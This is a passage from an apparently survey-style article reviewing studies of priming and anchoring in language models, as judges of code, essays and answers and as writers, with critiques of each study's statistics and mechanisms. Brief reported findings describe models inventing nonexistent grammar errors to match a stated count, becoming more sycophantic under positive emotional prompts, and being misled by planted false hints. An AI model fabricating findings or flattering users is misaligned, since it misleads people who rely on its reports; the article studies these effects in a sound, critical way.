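*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit concludes that the models drifted towards the more common answer, which would be assimilation.

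The study's numbers don't fit that conclusion. Temkit defines the bias score as the change in the probability of the history's majority answer. The score averaged −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories and +0.053 after mostly-"yes" histories. By this definition, "no" became less likely after both, and the drop was larger after mostly-"no" histories. That would be a general shift towards "yes" plus a contrast effect.

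A separate test of token probabilities supports this reading for two of the models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. When they reviewed code without any history, their average probabilities of "yes" were 0.13 and 0.14, and both rose after either kind of history. In another test on the same code, Llama's bias score after an evenly split history was −0.45. This score can hardly reflect a fall in "yes" answers, since the probability of "yes" was only about 0.14 without a history. The direction is less certain for the other ten models, so the study is poor evidence for assimilation.

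Other results don't depend on the direction. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls. The average shift was about 4 points on items where the model had always given the same answer without a history, and 13.5 points on those where it had been most undecided. This resembles Owusu and Feldman's finding that an anchor affects a model's estimate less when the model is certain. A judge's earlier verdicts therefore influence it most when it rates borderline items, where a small shift can decide the outcome.

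Temkit also had three models judge a batch sorted from good items to bad. Overall, the sorted batch showed no significant bias. Temkit treats the steady rise in "no" answers as a sign that the judge's own history was biasing it, but a perfect judge would show the same rise because the items get worse.

### Giving the judge a personality

Some studies of people link personality traits such as openness to weaker cognitive biases. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether telling a model to imitate a personality reduces threshold priming. They used GPT-3.5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all much less capable than the judges available in late 2026.

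The personalities were the high and low ends of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each personality, a language model listed keywords and then turned them into an instruction for the judge. The rest of the design followed the 2024 experiment, with queries from two newer collections and ten trials per query. The later passages had a true grade of 1 or 2, and the batches came in four lengths, giving eight configurations.

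For each of the eight configurations, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the average grades after strong and weak openings. The table shows how many configurations had a smaller difference with the personality than without it.

| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
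| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High extraversion | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Low extraversion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High neuroticism | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Low openness | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The best personality varied by model. High agreeableness reduced priming in every configuration for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Only low neuroticism reduced priming in more than half of the configurations for all three models. If the configurations were independent, a personality with no real effect would still appear to reduce priming in at least six of eight about 14% of the time, and the researchers tried ten personalities.

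The personalities themselves may not have caused the improvement. For Llama-3-8B, high and low neuroticism both helped in most configurations, and so did high and low openness. Any extra instruction might have had a similar effect, and a comparison with a neutral instruction of the same length could have tested this.

The counts also don't measure the size of the reduction. A fall in the difference from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall to zero, so the study doesn't show whether the remedy is worth using. The researchers also didn't check whether the grades remained accurate, which matters because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming but would be useless.

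### Several scores for one item

A judge often scores several qualities of one item in a single reply. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested this on summaries of news articles, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions from 2023. GPT-4 scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

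The researchers call this an anchoring effect, but the correlation alone can't show that the first score influenced the second. GPT-4 may have based both scores on the same overall assessment of each summary. The human correlation is also hard to compare with GPT-4's, because the experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, and scores that vary little tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

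A second test changed the position of coherence in the list. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a rank correlation with expert scores of 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. This is better evidence that earlier scores interfere, since only the order changed, but the drop is small and the study gives no confidence interval for it. An experimenter could test for anchoring directly by inserting a high or low coherence score that the model hadn't chosen and checking whether the consistency score moved toward it.

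In educational research, a halo effect is the influence of a rater's overall impression on separate sub-scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for this effect in twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, which scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for differences between the essays, judges and scoring criteria, then measured the halo effect as the correlation that remained between an essay's sub-scores.

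When each judge scored the criteria in separate calls, without access to its other scores, this measure fell by about half. Some of the halo therefore depends on scoring the criteria in one call. The rest may come from the judge's overall assessment of the essay.

People show halo effects too. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but it compared scores from different essay tests. A check that used the same tests for both found no credible evidence that the judges had more halo. The large gap between GPT-4 and the experts in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how newer judges compare with people.

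Judging criteria together can also make individual verdicts less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open-weight judges decided whether a text met each item on a list of criteria. Accuracy was lower in seven of eight settings when the judge handled the whole list at once. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, whether or not it was. The effects on gpt-oss-20b were smaller. Anchoring may not be the cause, since a long list may also be harder for a small model to process.

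### Scored examples that are meant to help

Developers sometimes put a scored example in the prompt on purpose, in the hope of making a judge's scores steadier.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions. Each question had four answers, one of which was correct. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call, with reasoning switched off. It succeeded on a question only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three.

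The scored example came from a different question, and GPT-5.4 itself had scored it beforehand. In the four versions of the prompt, the judge saw a good answer, a bad answer, one of each, or an example from another category of question. The table shows how often it picked the correct answer with one call per answer and with the average of eight calls.

| Example in the prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
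|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Low (a bad answer) | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| High (a good answer) | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Cross-category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| Both | 72.8% | 81.5% |

With a single call, adding an example raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The 95% interval around the accuracy without an example is about 2 points either way, so the ranking of the four versions could easily be due to chance. Lail and Markham suggest that a bad answer may make good ones easier to recognise. The cross-category example scored the same as a good answer from the same category, so any benefit probably comes from showing how the scale is used rather than from information about the subject.

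The examples added almost nothing when the judge's scores were averaged over eight calls. Averaging alone added nearly 10 points. Lail and Markham attribute this to both methods reducing random variation in the scores, so a developer who already averages has little to gain from an example.

These results don't show whether the example raised or lowered the scores. The judge saw the same example with all four answers to a question, so if the example lowered every score by one point, the winner and the measured accuracy would stay the same. Such a shift wouldn't matter to someone who only needs a ranking, but it could change which answers meet a fixed pass mark.

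### A reference answer with a stated score

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at how the scores moved. They gave five judges a reference answer to the same question as the answer under review, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the references for scores 1 to 4, and each checked that the other's text matched the description of its assigned score. The references for score 5 came with the dataset.

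When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B) tended to give scores near that number. This is assimilation, but the number may not be the cause. A reference labelled 2 was also a poor answer, so the text and the label changed together. Putting different scores on the same reference would separate their effects.

The full-mark reference had a different effect. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers when it had no reference, and to fewer when it had a reference labelled 5. The judge seems to have compared ordinary answers unfavourably with the perfect one, which is closer to a contrast effect.

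Full-mark references also led to the best overall agreement with human scores. For the two Qwen judges, only references with a score of 4 or 5 improved agreement. A developer who includes one reference answer therefore has some reason to choose an excellent one, at least with judges like these.

### When to expect contrast and when assimilation

The best evidence on the direction of the effect comes from experiments that changed the earlier material and compared ratings of the same items. Chen and colleagues found contrast in three of their four models at every batch length. Li and Ding changed the order of the proposals and found contrast in all three of their judges. In both studies, the earlier material was a different item.

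In the experiments that found assimilation, the judge saw a score closely tied to the item it was rating. Li and colleagues showed it the score of another answer to the same question. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed it a low score for the same text, and most judges lowered their own scores, though the rest of the metadata may have contributed. Sub-scores within one reply are also closely tied, but the evidence that one sub-score pulls the next toward it is weaker.

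Most of these results would make sense if judges use other items as standards of comparison but treat a score for the same item as evidence about it. A good item may then make the next one look worse, while a low score may pull down the new score for the same item. This is an inference across studies that used different models, tasks and scales, and none of them tested it directly.

There are also exceptions. The full-mark reference worked like a standard even though it answered the same question. Shokouhi and colleagues' human assessors showed assimilation after a single good document, even though it was a different item. The results for Llama-2-70B went in both directions.

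The batch experiments are evidence against a simpler explanation, that judges repeat the numbers they have recently produced. When a batch opened with strong items, GPT-4 had probably just written several high grades, yet it graded the next items lower than when the batch opened with weak ones.

A direct test would have one judge score one set of essays. Before each essay, the prompt would show a score of 2 or 5, labelled either as an earlier score for the same essay or as the score of a different essay printed above it. If the explanation is right, the 2 should lower the new score in the first case and raise it in the second. The test would also need a version where the other essay appears without a score, because a weak essay could raise the next score even if the number had no effect.

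## Primes and the quality of generated work

A prime can also affect what a model writes. Suppose a user asks for a company name right after discussing a passage about an Arctic expedition. The passage could change three things, which need separate measurements.

- Wording: the model reuses words or sentence patterns from the passage. Software can count these, for example as the share of words that two texts have in common.
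- Content: the model suggests a name to do with ice or exploration, even if it repeats no words. Researchers can compare meanings using embeddings, or have a judge look for the theme.
- Quality: the name suits the company better or worse. Measuring this takes a standard that doesn't depend on the prime, such as an answer key, a checklist or people's ratings.

A change in one of these measurements is weak evidence about the others. A model could choose "Northlight" entirely because of the Arctic passage, and it could still be a good name for the company. As with anchors, each measurement also needs a control condition without the prime.

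Whoever grades the quality of a response should not see the prime. A prompt that tells a model to answer as a cardiologist could also sway the grader, as the security engineer's label swayed some of the models that checked code. Hiding the prompt may not be enough, since the answer itself can reveal the role. A grader who measures content needs to know which theme to look for, but not which response followed the prime.

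### Repeated sentence patterns

The clearest evidence on wording comes from small models. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested seven base models from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters each. Each model read a sentence and then completed another, such as "The student sent the ...". The first sentence used a prepositional pattern ("gave the book to the man"), a double-object pattern ("gave the man the book") or neither.

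The table shows how often the completions used each pattern, averaged over the seven models. The two sentences had unrelated content.

| First sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Neither pattern | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| The other pattern | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| The same pattern | 27.3% | 9.0% |

All seven models used a sentence pattern, either prepositional or double-object, more often after a sentence with the same pattern than after one with the other pattern. The difference was 7.4 percentage points for the prepositional pattern and 4.7 for the double-object pattern. This comparison is the best test of structural priming because both kinds of sentence describe similar events, such as one person giving something to another.

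The share of prepositional sentences was 18 points higher after a prepositional first sentence than with no first sentence. This is a much larger effect, but much of it has little to do with copying sentence structure, because the share also doubled after a first sentence with the other pattern. One possible reason is that a sentence about giving makes the model more likely to write about giving.

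The effect was stronger when the second sentence reused a noun from the first, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the ...". The share of matching completions rose to 33.3% for the prepositional pattern and 21.2% for the double-object one. The design can't show whether the repeated word or the more connected story caused the increase.

Pucci and colleagues also found that completions with the same pattern as the first sentence shared more words with it and were closer to it in meaning. This doesn't show that copying a pattern changes the content, because the researchers sorted the completions by pattern after the models had written them. A completion about giving is likely to resemble the first sentence in both pattern and meaning.

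The percentages are approximate because a classifier labelled the completions. It agreed with human labels 86 to 90% of the time, but for one model only half of the completions it labelled prepositional really were. In a smaller sample labelled by hand, the differences after unrelated sentences went in the same direction, but most were too small to rule out chance.

### Themes that carry over into a new task

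*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a theme that a model has read about carries over into its later work. The test uses 100 items, each with two versions. In one version, the model reads an evocative passage on a theme such as an Arctic expedition or a volcanic eruption. In the control version, it reads a dry technical text, such as a specification for shipping containers. Both versions continue with the same two turns of neutral technical conversation and the same creative task, such as writing a tagline.

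GPT-4o-mini then compared the two responses and scored the theme's influence. A response that did not reflect the theme could score at most 20, and one that matched it in a single respect, such as setting or mood, at most 40. Scores from 45 to 60 meant a strong influence. The averages for 17 models ranged from 42.7 for Llama-3.3-70B to 52.0 for o4-mini, with GPT-5 at 49.7.

The scores suggest that the themes influenced every model despite the interruption, but the judge was not blind to the condition, because its task was to find thematic elements that appeared only in the response from the themed version. A judge that gives most pairs a score in the 40s would also produce this narrow range of scores. Having it score pairs of control responses would show how much influence it reports when there is no theme to find.

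The two passages also differed in style, so comparing an Arctic passage with an equally vivid one about a volcano would better isolate the effect of theme.

Qin and colleagues found some evidence that strong priming reduces quality. Models with higher priming scores broke more of the task's constraints, such as format rules, with a correlation of 0.63. With only 17 models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.85. The models also differ in many other ways. A better test would compare how many constraints the same model breaks after the themed passage and after the control.

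The benchmark tests memory, so a strong influence counts as a success. The same influence could be a nuisance to a user who has moved on to an unrelated task.

Including an example in a prompt can narrow the range of a model's ideas, an effect psychologists call fixation. If a user asks for ten product ideas and includes one as an example, each idea may be good, but all ten may resemble the example. Grading the ideas one at a time would not reveal this. An experimenter would need to collect sets of ideas written with no example and with each of several examples, then measure how similar the ideas within each set are.

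### More reported errors without better detection

Quality can appear to improve when only the numbers have changed. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, mentioned earlier, had six models list the grammatical errors in 123 passages, each with three to seven marked errors. Some prompts gave no error count, while others gave the correct count or a count two too high or two too low.

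One passage had four marked errors. When not told how many there were, GPT-4o reported one error, which was real. When told there were exactly six, it reported the same error and invented five more, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

The standard measures of detection are precision, the share of reported errors that are real, and recall, the share of real errors that the model reports. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The study also calculated a version of F1 from the counts alone, which assumes that reported errors are real until their number reaches the true total. The table shows both versions for this passage.

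| | No number | "Exactly 6" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 1 | 6 |
| Real errors found, out of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 100% | 17% |
| Recall | 25% | 25% |
| F1 from the errors themselves | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F1 from the counts alone | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The count-based score doubled while the real score halved.

Changing the stated number of errors from two below the true count to two above it raised the average reported count by 3.3 to 3.7 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average rose by only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both Gemini models reported too few errors with every prompt, so their small shifts may not reflect resistance to the stated number.

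In a further test on 83 passages, the models also had to correct the text. Giving them the correct number, rather than no number, raised the count-based score by 0.22 on average, but the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04.

On the main set of passages, all six models scored highest for locating errors when the prompt understated the number of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.28 without a number, 0.51 with the correct one and 0.56 with the low one. The score gives more weight to precision than to recall, so it probably rose because the models left out doubtful errors. This is an improvement only if the user minds false alarms more than missed errors.

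### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Changes in quality are easier to measure on mathematics problems because they have an answer key. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a short irrelevant sentence to a problem can make reasoning models about three times as likely to answer wrongly. The paper's results support this much less strongly than the headline suggests.

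They first had GPT-4o rewrite 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 could solve, with up to 20 attempts per problem to mislead DeepSeek-V3. This worked on 574 problems, and 114 of the rewritten versions also misled the stronger DeepSeek-R1. From these, the researchers picked three sentences that could be added to any problem and tested them on a sample of 225 problems. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the usual rate.

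| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The sentence about cats had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and only a small effect on the distilled model, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

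The threefold increase comes from the last row, which gives the model three chances to fail. DeepSeek-R1's usual error rate was 1.5%. If that is the rate for a single run, three runs without the added sentences could produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems. The combined rate with the three sentences was 4.5%. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives up to 8.2%, and the actual combined rate was 8.0%. The combined figures are therefore poor evidence that the sentences did any harm.

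The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested answer had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1, but doubling an error rate of 1.5% means only three or four more wrong answers in 225 problems. The researchers also chose sentences that had already misled a model, so these are not typical examples of irrelevant text.

The suggested answer is also an anchor, so it could have pulled answers towards 175. In the paper's example, the problem is to find Bob's weight, and the model's answer changes from 171.43 to 160 when the suggestion is present. But 160 is the correct answer, so the paper may have the two answers in the wrong order. If so, the suggestion moved the answer towards the anchor. Comparing a high suggestion with a low one would help to show whether suggestions have this effect.

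Wrong hints that look relevant can still mislead newer models. In *Seirênes* (2026), one model learned to write hints that begin with a valid step and then add a false one, such as assuming a symmetry that a figure doesn't have. The paper reports that these hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. This weakness differs from distraction by irrelevant text, such as a remark about cats, because a hint about the problem looks like evidence.

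### Politeness

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They put 198 difficult science questions to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, asking each question 100 times with each wording.

Neither saying "please" nor giving an order worked better overall. Each model answered every question 100 times. When a question counted as correct if most of the answers were right, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher with "please". GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with the order, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither model showed a significant difference when at least 90 answers, or all 100, had to be right.

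The wording did, however, make a large difference on some individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 attempts per wording, the gaps are far too large to be chance.

The results don't show that politeness caused the difference, though. The experiment used only one polite sentence and one command, and two equally polite sentences might differ just as much on a single question. Someone who tries both wordings on one question could easily infer a rule that fails on the next question.

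### Expert roles

Telling a model to act as an expert seems to do little to improve answers that are either right or wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, while another described the model as an instructor with a perfect score and told it to work through the options step by step.

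GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the plain prompt and 98.6% with the expert prompt, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%. For both models, a formal test showed that the true difference was smaller than 2 points. But with scores this high, they had almost no room to improve. Two small models that scored about 57% and 63% with the plain prompt didn't improve significantly either, though their results were too variable to rule out a modest benefit. The expert prompt also combined a role with a method, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

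Assigning a model a role can change the result more when the task is open-ended. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions had the same task and added rules, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. An LLM judge graded the answers to both versions using a checklist written from the version without the role, and software checked whether the answers followed the rules.

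The table shows the change when the prompt included the role, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
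| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

When given a role, most models wrote answers with more expert content, but every model broke more of the rules. In one example, a model answered a request about detecting sepsis with a generic prediction method. Adding "as a data scientist" to the request led to specific advice on patients with brain injuries, and the score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

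The loss in rule-following is more certain than the gains because it doesn't depend on a judge, and longer answers don't explain it. The gains were graded by Qwen3.5-397B, and the largest gains in expert depth were all for Qwen models. Judges from three other companies also found gains when they graded 200 of the pairs, so any bias towards Qwen models can't fully explain the gains, but it may have inflated the figures for Qwen.

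Three people also graded 100 of the pairs without knowing which answers came from the version with the role. They agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests that the judge's grading was reasonably reliable, although some answers may have revealed the role.

An expert role is partly an instruction, since a user who asks for a cardiologist's view wants a different answer. Details unrelated to the task are therefore a cleaner test of priming. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B often performed differently when the role included an irrelevant name or favourite colour.

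### Emotional lead-ins

Early work suggested that emotional language could improve models' performance. The best-known example, EmotionPrompt (2023), added emotionally charged text to prompts. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this study found substantial effects on performance across six models and 45 tasks, and that a follow-up extended the idea to negative emotions.

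Later tests have found much smaller effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question in six benchmarks. The models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and no emotion helped consistently. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

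The researchers published detailed figures for a set of school mathematics problems, on which they also tested a GPT-OSS model. The table shows accuracy with no emotional sentence, accuracy with a fearful one, and the range of accuracy across all six emotions.

| Model | No emotion | Fear | All six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.1% | 94.6–95.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.3% | 92.9–94.9% |
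| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.6–95.1% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.7–94.2% |

Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 8 points, although a poor paraphrase can also change the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues checked two other possible reasons for the small effects. Strengthening the wording from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference on medical questions. Sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o, though this check covered only one model and 219 questions.

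These results show that the 2023 study's findings don't extend to emotional sentences in general, and that adding one is not a reliable way to get more accurate answers. They don't directly refute the study, which used different prompts, models and tasks.

The researchers argue that emotion can still be useful if software picks the right emotion for each question. They trained a small program to do this, and it did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks they tried. But the benefit may have nothing to do with emotion. Even neutral changes of wording can affect the answers to individual questions, so a program that chose among six neutral sentences might do just as well.

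Emotional prompts can also affect aspects of quality other than accuracy. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), a study of a single model, found that positive emotional prompts made the model more sycophantic, while negative ones had little effect on sycophancy. All the emotional prompts, including angry ones, made its output less toxic.

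## Why earlier text moves the answer

A language model's answer may shift towards an earlier number because the model treats the number as evidence, because it tends to repeat what is in its context, or because of something like the processes behind human anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* argues that models of this kind can't avoid the effect. The three explanations predict different results, but most experiments so far fit more than one of them.

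### The number as evidence

Suppose a model's own estimate of a quantity is 200, and the prompt gives a figure of 400 from someone who may know the answer. The best estimate lies between the two, closer to whichever is more reliable. The standard formula for combining two independent, unbiased estimates is

estimate = (1 − w)b + wa, where w = s_b² / (s_b² + s_a²).

Here b is the model's own estimate, a is the anchor, and s_b and s_a are their uncertainties, measured as standard deviations. The weight w runs from 0, where the model ignores the anchor, to 1, where it copies it. If a high and a low anchor get the same weight, w is also the anchoring index. The table uses b = 200 and a = 400.

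| Situation | s_b | s_a | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 20 | 100 | 0.04 | 208 |
| Unsure model | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Model with almost no knowledge | 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 398 |
| Unsure model, number known to be random | 100 | unlimited | 0 | 200 |

The first three rows fit two findings. Bose found that gpt-oss-120b almost copied the anchor for invented quantities, and Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resist anchors even when their own answers are wrong. In the formula, w depends on how uncertain the model is, not on how wrong it is.

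The formula can describe the pattern in Owusu and Feldman's results, but it doesn't justify the shift. The difficulty is in the last row, since their anchors came from a slot machine and should have zero weight however unsure the model is.

Uncertainty about whether a number is relevant could justify a small shift, since most numbers in a prompt are there for a reason. If the unsure model in the table assigns a 10% chance to the 400 being a real estimate, its answer should be about 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 300 = 210. This uncertainty hardly justifies a large shift when the prompt makes clear that the number came from a slot machine.

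GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the formula in Jhang's experiment, since they followed the "reliable" source and almost ignored the random one. But they could already answer most of the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case where s_b is large.

The formula also predicts that a judge will lower its score more after an earlier score of 1.0 than after one of 3.9. The evidence from GPT-4.1 is mixed. For one text, the first digit of its score hardly depended on the earlier score, but for another, its full score clearly depended on it.

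The formula also predicts that relevant knowledge will make a model less uncertain and so weaken the anchor. Huang and colleagues gave two small models a background fact with each question, such as the number of UK households for a question about plastic waste. The share of anchored questions fell in only one of four comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 29% to 62% on the questions with an unrelated number. This is weak evidence against the formula, because a background fact such as the number of households could act as a second anchor.

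### Theories of anchoring in people

Psychologists have three main accounts of why people anchor.

- Insufficient adjustment: people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. This was Tversky and Kahneman's proposal.
- Selective accessibility: asking whether the answer might equal the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts then shape the estimate. Someone asked whether Gandhi lived past 79 may picture an old man.
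- Resource-rational adjustment: people adjust step by step, but each step takes effort, so they stop when another step would cost more than the accuracy it is likely to add. On this view some bias is a sensible price for a quick answer.

Rewards and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, according to Huang and colleagues' summary of the psychological literature. They should if anchoring occurs only because people stop adjusting too early, and this mismatch is one reason Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility in 1997. Under the resource-rational account, people should also adjust further when accuracy matters more, so the same finding counts against that account, at least where the reward was large enough to justify the effort.

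Adjustment has no obvious counterpart when a model computes a single token. Llama-3.1-8B passes every token through the same 32 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. In written reasoning, a model can start from the anchor and revise it over many tokens, so a larger reasoning budget should weaken the anchor. The results conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash seemed to follow a wrong reference figure less at high reasoning effort, while chain of thought made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to an earlier score.

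Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where its answers were not anchored. They suggest that other information had diluted the anchor. Prior knowledge could also explain both the fewer mentions and the stable answers, because a model that can already answer a question has little need to discuss the anchor.

The resource-rational account may also apply loosely to training. A model with limited capacity might learn a simple general rule to use numbers in the prompt, because doing so usually helps, and then apply it even to a number from a slot machine. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would fit the weaker effects in larger models.

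Selective accessibility has the closest parallel in language models, because earlier text normally changes the probability of related words. It predicts that an anchor will shift these probabilities as well as the final number. For example, luxury brands should be more probable after a question about whether the average new car costs more than $90,000 than after the same question with $15,000. Researchers can measure this in any model whose token probabilities are available, but the anchoring studies described here looked only at the numerical answers.

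The theory also predicts stronger anchoring when the model has to compare the answer with the anchor. In Huang and colleagues' tests, higher-or-lower questions anchored GPT-4o more often than questions with an unrelated number, as predicted, although the two kinds of question had different thresholds. The evidence explanation predicts the same difference, because a user who asks "Is it higher or lower than 2,500?" also hints that 2,500 is a reasonable guess.

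### Crediting parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how much the anchor contributes to a model's probabilities compared with the rest of the prompt. Each prompt had four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The possible answers were the percentages from 0% to 100%. The six models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, all small and long superseded.

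The method uses the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. The anchor is one of four fields, and the other three can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination, the software calculates the log-probability of an answer with and without the anchor. The Banzhaf value is the average of the eight differences. With only four fields, the software can try every combination instead of sampling.

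Higher anchors mostly led to higher estimates. Estimates typically differed by 7 percentage points between anchors of 10 and 65, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on a similar question. The anchor's Banzhaf value, which measures its average contribution, often moved in a different direction from the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, estimates usually rose with the high anchor while the Banzhaf value fell.

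This mismatch can arise because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers, whereas the estimate depends only on the answers' relative probabilities. If a high anchor doubled the probability of every percentage, the average contribution would rise by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), but the estimate wouldn't change. The Banzhaf values would be more informative if they compared answers near the anchor with answers far from it.

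Leaving out a field also produces odd prompts, such as one where a spinner stops but no number is given, and some of the field's measured contribution may be the model's response to a broken sentence. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found the mechanism inside the models, and the method can't reveal that mechanism because it changes only the input.

### Activation patching and the layer experiment

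Researchers study what happens inside a model by changing its internal state. In each layer of a typical language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at each position. The numbers they produce are called activations.

In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two versions of a prompt, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes the method as a way to locate the components that directly or indirectly affect the output. A large change means the copied activation carries information the answer depends on.

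Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions that had already shown anchoring. Each test had three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, anchor included, and the software saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the key tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question.
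3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back one clean activation at one token and layer.

The score is D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the noise moves the answer probabilities 0.8 away from the clean run and restoring one activation reduces that divergence to 0.3, the activation scores 0.5.

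Activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they generally mattered no more than those at the subject of the final question. The model's first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises early in the model.

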